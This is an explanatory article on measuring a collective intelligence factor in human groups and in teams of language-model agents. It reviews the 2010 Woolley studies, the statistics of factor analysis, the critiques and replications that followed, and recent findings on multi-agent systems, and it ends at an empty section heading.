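# Measuring collective intelligence in language model agent teams and human-AI teams

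## What a collective intelligence factor is and how it was first measured

The collective intelligence factor, or c factor, is a single statistical factor that its proponents use to summarise how well a group performs across many different tasks. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* after testing 192 small groups of people. They modelled it on an older measure for individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have long summarised that tendency in one number. If groups follow the same pattern, a group's performance on a varied set of tasks could predict how it will handle work it has never tried, which would help people choose or improve teams.

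Other researchers have since both replicated and disputed the human finding. *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar factor in groups of language model agents, which are programs built on the kind of AI that runs chatbots. The statistical methods used for human groups apply almost unchanged to these agents, as do many of the doubts about those methods.

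### Correlation, factors and general intelligence

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and at 0, knowing one score doesn't help predict the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance (the spread in scores) that the two sets have in common, so tests that correlate at 0.5 share a quarter of their variance.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren's marks in apparently unrelated subjects all correlated positively. The correlation was 0.67 between French and mathematics, and 0.51 between music and mathematics. Spearman proposed that performance in every subject depended on one general ability and on an ability specific to that subject. Psychologists call the general ability the general intelligence factor, or g.

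Factor analysis is the method behind such claims. It explains correlations among many scores by a few unobserved variables, the factors. With a single factor, the model for a standardised score on task *i* is

score on task *i* = (loading of task *i* × standing on the factor) + remainder,

where the remainder holds everything peculiar to that task, luck included. The loading is the strength of the link between one task's score and the factor. A task with a loading of 0.8 owes 64% of its variance to the factor. The model also makes a prediction that anyone can check against the data: two tasks should correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 imply a correlation of 0.4.

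A factor describes differences among the people or groups in a sample, so it can't be computed from one group tested alone, and a group's standing on c is always relative to the other groups in the study. Finding a factor also does not prove that a single cause lies behind it. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that test scores could correlate positively without any general ability. If the mind consisted of many small independent units and each test drew on a large sample of them, any two tests would share some units, and their scores would correlate. Correlations between groups' scores on different tasks could have the same explanation.

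A single factor explains even more of the variance in test scores among individual language models than among people. In individual intelligence testing, the first factor usually accounts for 30–50% of the variance, according to Woolley and colleagues. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks, or standard test sets. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so a model that does well on one of these benchmarks very probably does well on the rest.

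### Agents, shared weights and organisation

An agent is a language model run with its own instructions, context and sometimes tools. The context is the text available to the model as it writes, such as the task and earlier messages. A tool is a program the model can call, such as a web search. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, add that agents can reason, plan and act. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines an agent more formally by its underlying model, the prompt that sets its role, and the tools it can call.

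A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that govern how it responds to any text. Agents share weights when they run the same trained model, even if their instructions or context differ, as when one acts as the programmer and another as the reviewer. Most current multi-agent systems are of this kind, according to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*. Human groups have no real equivalent, and the nearest would be a committee of copies of one person, each with a different briefing.

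A team also needs an organisation, meaning the rules for which agents exchange messages, in what order, and how they reach a joint answer. Zhou and colleagues treat the agents as points in a network. Each agent first answers alone. In later rounds it receives the previous answers of the agents it is linked to and revises its own. After the last round, an aggregation rule merges all the answers into one. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, used a looser organisation, in which four agents discussed a problem for four rounds in random speaking order, then decided by majority vote. The same four models could score differently under the two arrangements, so an AI "group" is always a set of agents together with an organisation.

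### The 2010 studies

Woolley and colleagues wanted to know whether groups have one general ability or several unrelated ones, as personality research finds several independent traits in individuals. They defined collective intelligence as "the general ability of the group to perform a wide variety of tasks". They recruited 699 people, assigned them at random to groups of two to five, and gave each group a series of different tasks.

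Study 1 had 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. The researchers drew tasks from every part of a classification by the psychologist Joseph McGrath, which sorts group tasks by the kind of coordination they require. Woolley describes its four types in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*. "Generate" tasks require many divergent ideas, "choose" tasks require agreement on the best or correct answer, "negotiate" tasks require members to resolve conflicting interests, and "execute" tasks reward quick and accurate joint action. The variety matters because it would be unsurprising if groups that were good at one word puzzle were also good at another.

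The published correlations cover five tasks: brainstorming, matrix reasoning (a type of visual puzzle), collective moral judgement, planning a shopping trip, and typing. All ten pairwise correlations were positive, with an average of 0.28. The weakest, 0.12, was between brainstorming and moral judgement, and the strongest, 0.50, was between matrix reasoning and typing. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the groups' scores and the second for 18%.

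At the end of the session, each group played checkers against a computer. The researchers kept this criterion task out of the battery to check whether the factor predicts performance on a new task. They used the loadings to calculate a c score for each group, and that score correlated with checkers performance at 0.52. The single task with the highest correlation was typing, at 0.44. The average intelligence of the members correlated with checkers performance at only 0.18, and the intelligence of the most intelligent member at 0.13. Woolley and colleagues also put c and average intelligence into one regression, which estimates the contribution of each while holding the other constant. The coefficient was 0.51 for c and 0.08 for average intelligence.

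A correlation of 0.52 is large by the standards of psychology, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only forty groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to about 0.71. The groups also played checkers on the same day, with the same members, straight after the other tasks. The result therefore supports the claim that a group's relative standing lasts from one task to the next within a session, but doesn't show whether it lasts for months. The authors listed whether collective intelligence could predict a sales or management team's effectiveness over the long term as an open question.

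Study 2 was larger, with 152 groups of two to five members, and used a broader sample of tasks and a different test of individual intelligence. The first factor accounted for 44% of the variance and the second for 20%. Some of the groups did five further tasks, for a total of ten, and their results also fitted a single general factor.

This time the criterion was an architectural design task modelled on a complex research and development problem. The researchers first gave it to 63 people working alone, whose individual intelligence predicted their results with a correlation of 0.33. When groups did the task, the average intelligence of their members had a correlation of 0.18 with the result, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In a regression, c had a coefficient of 0.36, compared with 0.05 for average intelligence. In the corresponding analysis, the intelligence of the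 highest-scoring member had a coefficient of 0.12.

These correlations are too imprecise to show that intelligence matters when people work alone but not when they work in groups. With 63 people, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.53, and 0.18 is well within it. Random assignment also tends to weaken the correlation for groups, because averaging over several members makes groups differ less than individuals do, and a narrower spread tends to produce a weaker correlation.

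In Study 1, c had a correlation of 0.19 with the average intelligence of a group's members and 0.27 with the intelligence of its best member. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but with only forty groups, a correlation had to exceed about 0.31 to reach the usual threshold. When the researchers combined the two studies, the correlations were 0.15 for the average and 0.19 for the best member, and both were significant. Member intelligence was therefore weakly related to c in these groups, and c predicted performance on the criterion tasks much better than member intelligence did.

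### How much is 43%?

The share of variance is the figure that later papers quote most readily, and readers easily mistake it for more than it is. Suppose a battery has *k* tasks and every pair correlates at the same value *r*. In the table of correlations, each row then holds a single 1 (the task's correlation with itself) and *k* − 1 copies of *r*. The row total, 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, is the eigenvalue of the first factor, meaning the amount of variance it accounts for, in units of one task. The whole battery has *k* units. So

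share of the first factor = [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*.

*Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices* (Stepanov, Herrmann and Guhr, 2021) gives this formula as the exact result for equal positive correlations. When the correlations are unequal, the true share is at least what the formula gives for the average *r*.

Five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28 yield (1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5, or 42%, one percentage point below the published figure. The difference arises because the correlations are uneven. Matrix reasoning, typing and the shopping trip correlate with one another at 0.44 on average, while the seven correlations that involve brainstorming or moral reasoning average 0.21. The c score also correlates more strongly with matrix reasoning (0.86) and typing (0.80) than with moral reasoning (0.42) and brainstorming (0.38). These values are somewhat inflated because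 each task is part of the score.

By the same formula, the first factor accounts for 20% of the variance even when five tasks are completely uncorrelated, because each task is a fifth of the battery. Chance correlations in real samples raise that figure. Among forty groups, two unrelated tasks will typically show a correlation of about 0.16 in one direction or the other, and factor analysis picks out whichever combination of tasks happens to correlate best. The standard correction is parallel analysis, in which researchers generate random scores for the same number of groups and tasks, run the same calculation many times, and keep only factors that exceed what the random scores produce. Woolley and colleagues reported a threshold eigenvalue of 1.38 from this procedure, which is about 28% of the variance over five tasks. Their first factor in Study 1 had an eigenvalue of about 2.16, or 43%,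 which should be compared with that 28% rather than with zero. The second factors in both studies fell below the threshold.

The share of variance explained by the first factor depends partly on the number of tasks in the battery, which complicates comparisons between studies. With an average correlation of 0.28, the share is 35% for ten tasks and 32% for twenty, and it falls towards 28% as more tasks are added. Woolley and colleagues point out that 43% is in the middle of the usual 30–50% range for individual intelligence tests, but reaching 43% requires an average correlation of about 0.37 with ten tests and only 0.29 with five. To interpret a reported share, readers therefore need to know both the number of tasks and the average correlation.

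The 2010 paper also reports smaller figures from principal axis extraction, a variant of factor analysis that covers only the variance that tasks have in common. By this method, the first factor accounted for 31% in Study 1 and 35% in Study 2. The 43% came from a calculation over all the variance in the scores, including luck and whatever is peculiar to one task. If all the correlations between tasks were equal, the principal axis share would be *r* itself, or 28%, so 31% is not surprising. The 28% noise threshold applies to the calculation that gave 43%, so comparing it with the 31% doesn't show that the factor barely exceeded noise.

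Woolley and colleagues also ran a confirmatory analysis, which tests whether the observed correlations differ from a one-factor model's predictions by more than chance. Neither study found a significant difference (P = 0.89 and P = 0.32). This supports a single factor, but less strongly than the near-perfect fit might suggest, because a test on forty groups has little power to detect a second factor of moderate size.

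### What went with a high c score

The paper became famous for finding three group characteristics that predicted c, while several that a manager might expect to matter, including group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction, did not.

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with c | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Average social sensitivity of members | 0.26 | "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test |
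| Variance in number of speaking turns | −0.41 | Electronic badges, in a subset of groups |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 | Composition of the group |

In the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, people look at photographs of eyes and judge what the person is thinking or feeling. Groups whose members scored higher on it tended to have a higher c. The figure for speaking turns is negative because it measures inequality, and groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to have a lower c. This figure is the largest of the three in magnitude, but it rests on the fewest groups, since only some of them wore the badges. The badges counted turns regardless of content, so a useless remark affected the measure as much as a correct answer. The count has no obvious equivalent among language model agents, because a program may assign their turns in advance.

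The result for women appears to be explained largely by social sensitivity. Women in the sample scored higher on the eyes test than men, and a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link passes through a third variable, supported this explanation. The three characteristics also overlap. When the researchers entered all three into one regression, using the groups with complete data, the predictors had similar strength, but only social sensitivity reached statistical significance (coefficient = 0.33, P = 0.05).

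These findings do not show what would happen if someone intervened. The researchers did not instruct any group to divide its speaking turns evenly. Balanced talk may improve performance, or a group that is doing well may leave more room for everyone to speak. A designer who imposes strict turn-taking on a team because of the −0.41 correlation is assuming that the first explanation is correct.

### Consistency across tasks and gain over members

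Researchers use "collective intelligence" for two different properties, which Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, trace to two streams of work. One stream follows the 2010 paper and studies consistency, or whether groups that excel at one task also excel at others. The other studies synergy, which is team performance above a stated baseline drawn from the members working apart. A team shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it does better than its best member. Pappu and colleagues also count a tie with the best member as strong synergy. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* notes in its review of earlier research that groups often have difficulty beating even their average member.

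A collective intelligence factor and a gain can each occur without the other. The invented scores below show this for four teams on two tasks, first with a perfect factor and no gain, then with a gain for every team on both tasks and no factor.

| Team | Factor only: best member alone, on each task | Factor only: team on task 1 / task 2 | Synergy only: best member alone, on each task | Synergy only: team on task 1 / task 2 |
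|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 / 40 | 50 | 55 / 60 |
| B | 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 | 60 / 70 |
| C | 60 | 60 / 60 | 50 | 65 / 55 |
| D | 70 | 70 / 70 | 50 | 70 / 65 |

A collective intelligence factor and synergy can each occur without the other. With only a factor, teams' results on the two tasks correlate perfectly, but no team does better than its best member would have done alone. If there is only synergy, every team beats its best member on both tasks, but the correlation between tasks is zero, so a team's result on the first task doesn't help predict its result on the second.

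The two properties also require different experiments. Synergy can be calculated for one team on one task, if the team's members also do that task alone. Finding a factor requires many teams and several tasks, but the members never need to work alone. Woolley and colleagues gave their participants an intelligence test but did not have each of them do the brainstorming or checkers alone, so their 43% does not show whether any of the groups gained from working together.

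Recent work on AI conflates the two meanings. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the 2010 research for the finding that one factor predicts group performance across tasks. They then define collective intelligence as a group outcome that surpasses the best individual's, and credit that definition to Woolley's work as well. They planted posts containing problems on MoltBook, a social platform with more than two million agents, and observed how the other agents responded. The society did worse than individual frontier models on hard reasoning questions, mostly because agents seldom replied to one another. They conclude that collective intelligence was absent. That conclusion is fair for strong synergy but doesn't apply to a c factor, because they tested only one society and had no other groups to compare it with.

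The same is true of the teams that Pappu and colleagues tested, which scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member on demanding benchmarks. Teams like these could still show a strong collective intelligence factor. If every team loses a similar fraction of its best member's score, the teams with better models still score higher on every task, and the correlations between task scores remain.

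Language model teams could realistically show a collective intelligence factor without synergy, because single models already rank in much the same order from one benchmark to the next. Teams that only passed on their strongest model's answers would rank in the same order as those models. If a hundred such teams, with models of varying quality, completed a battery of tasks, factor analysis would find a large first factor even though the models in each team had not worked together.

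## Whether the factor holds up in human groups

Long before anyone tested teams of language models, psychologists suspected that a group factor might only reflect the members' individual ability. Critics of the human c factor have also argued that it is too weak to matter, and that a few groups that made little effort could have produced it. The original researchers have responded, other teams have tried to replicate the finding, and several have pooled the data. The two sides often report correlations of similar size, so they disagree mostly about what the correlations mean.

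### How strong does a factor have to be?

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that support for the factor was generally weak. Their first objection is that the factor accounts for little of the variance in many of the tasks. In the first 2010 study, for instance, brainstorming had a loading of 0.32, so the factor accounted for about a tenth of its variance. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argued that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all affect how a team does, and that group dynamics are too complex for one general factor.

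Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misinterpreted this evidence, though they agreed that measures of collective intelligence need improvement. What counts as a weak factor depends on the yardstick. A common one is the average variance extracted, which is the mean of the squared loadings. For the five tasks of the first 2010 study it is

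(0.32² + 0.73² + 0.36² + 0.57² + 0.69²) / 5 = 31%.

In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) used 49 loadings from eight samples to calculate the average share of variance in task scores that the factor explains. They got 30% overall, with individual samples between 22% and 37%. Some methodologists ask for at least 50%, because below that level error explains more of the variance in a typical task's scores than the factor does.

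The c factor fails that criterion, but g can fail it too. Rowe and colleagues gave 85 students a short, established intelligence test. A single factor fitted the scores very well, yet its average variance extracted was also 30%. Archives of individual test results also contain many low, zero and negative correlations, yet psychologists have built widely accepted theories of intelligence on them. Rejecting c on this ground alone would mean rejecting much of the evidence for g.

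The weak loadings do limit what a c score can tell anyone. If the average variance extracted is 30%, two typical tasks correlate at about 0.30. A score from *k* such tasks then correlates with one further task of the same kind at

√*k* × *r* / √[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*],

which for five tasks is 0.45. The score would account for a fifth of the variance in the new task. That is useful for comparing many teams, but it leaves most of any one team's result unexplained.

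### Groups that did not try

Credé and Howardson also saw signs that some groups had made little effort. A group of bored volunteers does badly at everything, so its scores create a correlation between tasks that may have nothing else in common. (A team of agents whose run crashes would have the same effect on the scores.)

Very few such groups are needed, as some invented figures show. Suppose two tasks are unrelated among groups that try. A share *p* of the groups do not try, and they score *d* standard deviations lower on both tasks. Their joint drop adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the covariance of the two tasks and the same amount to the variance of each, so

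correlation = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² / [1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²].

If 5% of groups score three standard deviations lower, the correlation is 0.4275 / 1.4275, or 0.30. The table gives the result for other values.

| Drop in score on both tasks | 5% of groups idle | 10% idle | 20% idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

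In a study of forty groups, 5% is two groups. If those two idled through all five tasks in a battery, every pair of tasks would correlate at about 0.30 and the first factor would account for 44% of the variance, almost exactly the figure from 2010. Parallel analysis would not detect the problem, because these correlations exceed chance. A criterion task would not detect it either if the same two groups also idled through that task, because the c score would then correlate with the criterion task at 0.45.

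Researchers can check whether the correlations come from two idle groups by recalculating them without the lowest-scoring groups. If they do, the correlations disappear. A factor that runs through the whole sample still appears, though it is a little weaker because the remaining groups differ less.

In their 2018 reply, Woolley and colleagues argued that the data do not support the low-effort explanation. The original study partly supports them, since members' motivation did not predict c, but motivation was measured by questionnaire, which is a poor way to detect people who aren't trying. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*. They tested pairs of students and looked for non-genuine attempts by watching the sessions, checking for very fast answers and asking the participants. They excluded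 34 of 244 students for non-genuine attempts or for practical reasons such as computer crashes. The remaining 105 pairs still showed a common factor across three tasks.

Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found that groups that communicated more had higher c scores, with a correlation of 0.52 when they spoke face to face and 0.47 when they typed. Members of good groups may have more to say to one another, but the same pattern would appear if some groups made little effort and therefore both communicated less and scored lower.

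Effort is also a real characteristic of a group, and a team that neglects five tasks may well neglect the sixth. In that sense the factor would be real even if effort caused all of it. But people who are bored in a paid laboratory session may work hard at their jobs, so a c score caused by effort would be weak evidence about teams elsewhere.

### The ability of the members

Finally, Credé and Howardson argue that the data are nested because each group score contains the contributions of particular people, who bring the same abilities to every task. Rowe and colleagues report that when Credé and Howardson removed individual ability from the group scores in simulations, hardly any common variance was left. The 2018 reply rejects this explanation too.

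The 2010 figures allow a rough test of whether members' average ability explains the factor. If ability were the only thing the five tasks had in common, it would have to correlate with each task at √0.28, or 0.53, to produce the observed average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. It would then correlate with a five-task c score at about 0.81. An intelligence test that captured only half the variance in members' real ability should still correlate with c at about 0.57. The correlation in the two 2010 studies together was 0.15. So either something other than ability produced most of the factor, or the intelligence tests did not measure the abilities that mattered for those tasks.

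Bates and Gupta (2017) found the opposite. Rowe and colleagues report that in those studies, members' average IQ accounted for more than 80% of the variance in the groups' test scores. Bates and Gupta concluded that c is an indirect measure of the members' own intelligence. Their three samples were small, with 26, 40 and 40 groups, so the estimate is rough. But a correlation of 0.15 implies about 2% of shared variance, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 80%.

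The choice of tasks is a better explanation. Bates and Gupta gave their groups tests known to measure g well, such as matrix puzzles and word problems, whereas the 2010 groups also typed and planned a shopping trip. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found both patterns in one sample of 29 student groups. Members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on matrix puzzles, which were also part of the individual test, but at only 0.24 with the group's score on the whole battery. Blanchard and colleagues likewise found a high correlation, 0.65, between members' intelligence and the c of their pair. They measured individual intelligence with half the items of a matrix test and used the other half in the pair's battery.

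The largest dataset comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, c. How a group collaborated predicted c most strongly, followed by members' individual skill and then the group's composition. With so many groups, sampling error is a much smaller concern than in Bates and Gupta's work.

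However, the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Rowe and colleagues object that Riedl and colleagues included only their own studies, all with the same online battery, and left out published work by others, most of which disagreed with their results. About half of the 22 studies had appeared in print. Comparing process with skill also needs care, because researchers often measure process while the group is working on the battery, as Engel and colleagues did with the amount of talk. Such a measure partly records how the group's session went, which gives it an advantage over an intelligence test that each member takes alone.

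If collaboration is the main source of c, the factor may also be less new than it seemed in 2010. In their 2021 review, Rowe and colleagues cite LePine and others' meta-analysis of 138 studies, which found a general factor in the quality of teamwork that correlated at 0.27 with team performance. "Intelligence" would then be a misleading name for what management researchers already studied as teamwork.

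### Prediction and replication

For choosing or improving teams, the cause of the factor may matter less than whether it predicts performance outside the battery. In their 2021 meta-analysis, Rowe and colleagues pooled nine correlations between c and a criterion task, from eight samples with 857 groups. The average correlation was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), but the individual results varied widely.

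| Criterion | Groups | Correlation with c |
|---|---|---|
| Learning over ten rounds of a coordination game | 98 | 0.58 |
| Checkers against a computer | 40 | 0.52 |
| Learning gains over four exams in six weeks | 59 | 0.29 |
| Group synergy in the same exams | 59 | 0.29 |
| Architectural design | 152 | 0.28 |
| Student projects, rated by peers | 116 | 0.25 |
| Student presentation, after a delay of about a semester | 115 | 0.11 |
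| Ranking of survival equipment for a crew stranded on the moon | 29 | 0.10 |
| Change in learning behaviour over six months in video-game teams | 248 | −0.15 |

The highest value is the least secure because Rowe and colleagues obtained it by taking the square root of the variance that a regression explained, which can't give a negative result. The two criteria with the longest delays have two of the three lowest values, so these results give little reason to think that c predicts a team's effectiveness over months. However, the video-game figure measures a change in how teams learned, and a team could play better than others without learning faster.

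The average correlation of 0.26 is also lower than the correlation of about 0.45 that, as calculated above, a five-task score should have with new tasks resembling those in the battery. This implies that the criterion tasks had less in common with the battery tasks than the battery tasks had with one another.

Members' average IQ correlated even more weakly with the criterion tasks in these studies, at 0.06 across five samples, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.20. Taken alone, this comparison favours c. But Rowe and colleagues also cite three earlier meta-analyses of group performance in general, in which average IQ had a mean correlation of 0.28. Testing members separately may therefore predict a team's performance about as well as testing the group, and individual scores remain usable when the team changes.

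Most of the studies were too small to settle the question. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. A study needs about 84 groups to reach that level for a correlation of 0.30. Of the 19 samples in the review, only four had enough groups to detect a correlation of 0.26 reliably. Small studies often miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find, so low power weakens the evidence both for and against the factor.

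The replication record is the biggest problem for supporters of the factor. Every attempt by Woolley and researchers affiliated with her succeeded. Independent researchers contributed seven samples, and Rowe and colleagues report that all of those attempts failed partly or completely. Only one of the eight samples in the criterion analysis, the 29 groups that did the moon task, was independent.

The replications described as failures had very different results. Bates and Gupta found positive correlations between all their tasks and a dominant first factor, which accounted for 40% of the variance in one study and 50% in another. Their result counts against c because they attributed this factor to IQ. The correlations were also all positive in the 29 student groups, but the researchers preferred a two-factor model. Barlow and Dennis were the only independent researchers who found that tasks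 were essentially unrelated. Others have thus reproduced the 2010 paper's positive correlations, but have not confirmed its conclusion that they reflect a general ability distinct from the members' own intelligence.

Rowe and colleagues argue in their review that nobody has firmly established the case against the c factor, and that its ability to predict performance shows some promise. They still advise organisations to keep using individual intelligence tests until independent researchers replicate the factor and show that it adds something beyond g.

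### Groups that communicate only by text

Two experiments on text-only groups reached opposite results. In one, Engel and colleagues randomly assigned 68 groups of four to work either face to face or through text chat. The first factor accounted for 49% of the variance in the 32 face-to-face groups and 41% in the 36 online groups. With eight scores in the analysis, 41% implies an average correlation between scores of at most 0.33. The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test predicted c about equally well in both conditions, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.55, although members of the online groups never saw one another's faces.

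Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, found no collective intelligence factor. In the study, which they describe in *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017), 86 groups of three to five people worked on four tasks and communicated through Gmail chat. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this result, because a single correlation across 86 groups has a standard error of about 0.10, and an average over several pairs of tasks varies less than that. If the true average were near 0.27, the study would almost never produce −0.05.

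In the table that Rowe and colleagues compiled, Barlow and Dennis's first factor still accounts for 42% of the variance. That is little evidence of a common factor, because the analysis used only three tasks, and unrelated scores would have given 33%.

Barlow and Dennis concluded that the 2010 factor reflects skill at working face to face and does not carry over to other media. The online groups of Engel and colleagues count against that explanation, because they also communicated only by text and still showed a factor. The two studies differed in other ways:

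- **Tasks.** Engel and colleagues used a broad battery that included matrix puzzles, Sudoku, word unscrambling, typing, memory and pattern detection. Many of these have a correct answer. Barlow and Dennis used brainstorming, a choice among college applicants, a shopping plan and a more complex exercise in running a candy factory.
- **Software.** Engel and colleagues built an online system that moved all members through the tasks together, with fixed time limits and a shared workspace. The other groups had an ordinary chat program and had to organise more of the work themselves.

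Rowe and colleagues blame the tasks. They note that the complex exercise was supposed to combine the demands of the other three but correlated with them at only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15, and that nobody had shown the tasks to be reliable measures of intelligence. Barlow and Dennis had partly anticipated this objection. Before the main study, they gave the same tasks to 91 people working alone and found a single factor, which correlated at 0.32 with a standard intelligence test. The tasks could evidently produce a factor under some conditions, so something about working in groups over chat probably weakened it.

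Barlow's doctoral thesis suggests that a c factor can depend on how groups are organised as well as on their members. It compared 64 control groups with 65 groups in an experimental condition, all working online on three tasks. According to the table by Rowe and colleagues, the factor appeared only in the experimental condition. A conference paper by Barlow and Dennis with the same two sample sizes is titled *Group coordination structuring*, so the treatment was presumably a procedure for organising the groups' work. The effect was modest. The first factor accounted for 46% of the variance, which with three tasks means an average correlation of no more than 0.19.

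### One factor or several?

Team scores may also correlate within clusters of tasks but only weakly between clusters. In *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, Graf, Gimpel and Barlow pooled 13 studies with 745 teams and found almost no correlation between different types of task. A one-factor model fitted badly, and they instead proposed three factors, for generating ideas, resolving conflicts and executing tasks.

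That result is hard to reconcile with the raw data. Rowe and colleagues counted the correlations in 12 samples, nearly all of which Graf and colleagues had also used, and 163 of 171 were positive. Their average should be well above zero. Graf and colleagues had adjusted statistically for whether teams met in person, online or both, which may have removed much of the correlation. Each of their three factors also has a high loading on only one type of task, which means the adjusted scores were unrelated to one another. Graf and colleagues described their results as initial.

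A later review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues (2022), summarised by both Blanchard and colleagues and Rowe and colleagues (2024), reached a more moderate conclusion. It found a single factor only across well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to one correct answer. Performance had several dimensions on ill-structured tasks, which are ambiguous and allow several good answers. These include planning, creative work and decisions that involve conflicting interests.

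This distinction could explain much of the earlier disagreement. Barlow and Dennis relied mainly on ill-structured tasks and found no factor. The two tasks with the lowest loadings in the first 2010 study, brainstorming and moral reasoning, were also ill-structured. Another possible explanation is that scores on ill-structured tasks may be unreliable, because judges often have to assign them and a group may get only one attempt at each task. Unreliable scores correlate weakly even when the abilities behind them are closely related. If two abilities correlate at 0.60 but half the variance in each score is noise, the scores correlate at 0.30. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give each group several versions of the same ill-structured task.

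In their 2024 experiment, Rowe and colleagues divided the tasks differently, using the long-standing distinction between fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge. Their 29 groups did five tasks. Matrix puzzles, brainstorming and a memory task formed a fluid factor, and two vocabulary tests formed a crystallised factor. The two factors correlated at only 0.25.

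The evidence for this split is thin. Neither model fitted well. The two-factor model scored 0.83 on the comparative fit index and the one-factor model scored 0.69, while researchers usually want at least 0.90. Adding the second factor used one degree of freedom and reduced the chi-squared statistic, which measures the mismatch between model and data, from 10.25 to 6.93. That drop of 3.32 is less than the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual threshold. One would also expect two vocabulary tests to correlate more with each other than with brainstorming, whatever the structure of collective intelligence.

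The same experiment failed to confirm the group characteristics that had predicted c in 2010, but it was too small to rule them out. For example, average social sensitivity correlated with the group's total score at 0.27, almost the same as the original 0.26, but with 29 groups a correlation must reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant. The correlation of about 0.10 with the moon task is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly −0.27 to 0.46.

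Thirty participants also shared their grades for group assignments at university. The grades correlated at 0.40 with the students' own IQ scores and at 0.47 with the scores of their experimental groups. However, the students had presumably done many of those assignments with people outside their experimental group. If so, the correlation with group scores can't show that a particular group's ability persists, and it may simply reflect each student's own ability.

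Some of the factor's supporters have also moved to a more complex model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed data on 1,356 groups from 22 studies, the same totals as in the 2021 meta-analysis. The model that fit best was a hierarchy in which a general factor accounts for the correlations among three narrower ones, which they interpret as collective memory, attention and reasoning. It fit especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to develop ways of thinking together. However, with three narrower factors, the model has three loadings to fit three correlations, so the general factor will normally fit whatever the data are. The good fit therefore supports the division into memory, attention and reasoning more than it supports a general ability above them.

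Blanchard and colleagues, by contrast, did find a single factor in their study of pairs, as one would expect from the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured tasks. The pairs applied decision rules, solved numerical problems with tempting wrong answers and solved matrix puzzles. All three tasks had one correct answer. The loadings were 0.60, 0.86 and 0.65, so the average variance extracted was about 50%, higher than in any of the eight samples that Rowe and colleagues had examined. Members' intelligence, confidence and social sensitivity (measured with a different test) all predicted the pair's c, but equal turn-taking did not.

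They had started with four tasks, however, and removed a quiz on Australian geography that had a loading of only 0.21. The quiz was unreliable, which is a reasonable ground for dropping it, but dropping a task that doesn't fit inevitably strengthens the factor. Pairs may also differ from larger groups. Two people have less to coordinate, and on two of the three remaining tasks each member answered every question alone just before the pair discussed it, so individual ability could influence the joint answer unusually directly.

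### What a careful reader may conclude

Supporters and critics of a single factor report similar average correlations between tasks. The average was 0.28 in the first 2010 study, 0.27 in the meta-analysis by Riedl and colleagues, and 0.26 in the 29 groups that Rowe and colleagues used to argue against a single factor. It is reasonable to expect groups that do well on one structured task to do somewhat better on others in the same session. There is much less reason to expect this for tasks without a clear correct answer, especially when groups have to organise themselves over text chat.

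The evidence does not yet show that c is an ability of the group beyond the abilities of its members. The studies that found the weakest link between c and individual intelligence mostly gave individuals and groups different kinds of test, while those that found the strongest link gave them similar ones. Rowe and colleagues recommend an experiment that could settle the question by giving parallel versions of the same validated tests to people alone and in groups, then checking whether the group scores still share a factor after accounting for individual ability. It would need far more groups than the critics have tested and a wider range of tasks than Riedl and colleagues used. Until someone runs it, a c score is best read as a modest predictor of performance on similar tasks, reflecting an unknown mixture of ability, effort and teamwork.

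## Choosing the tasks and the teams to test

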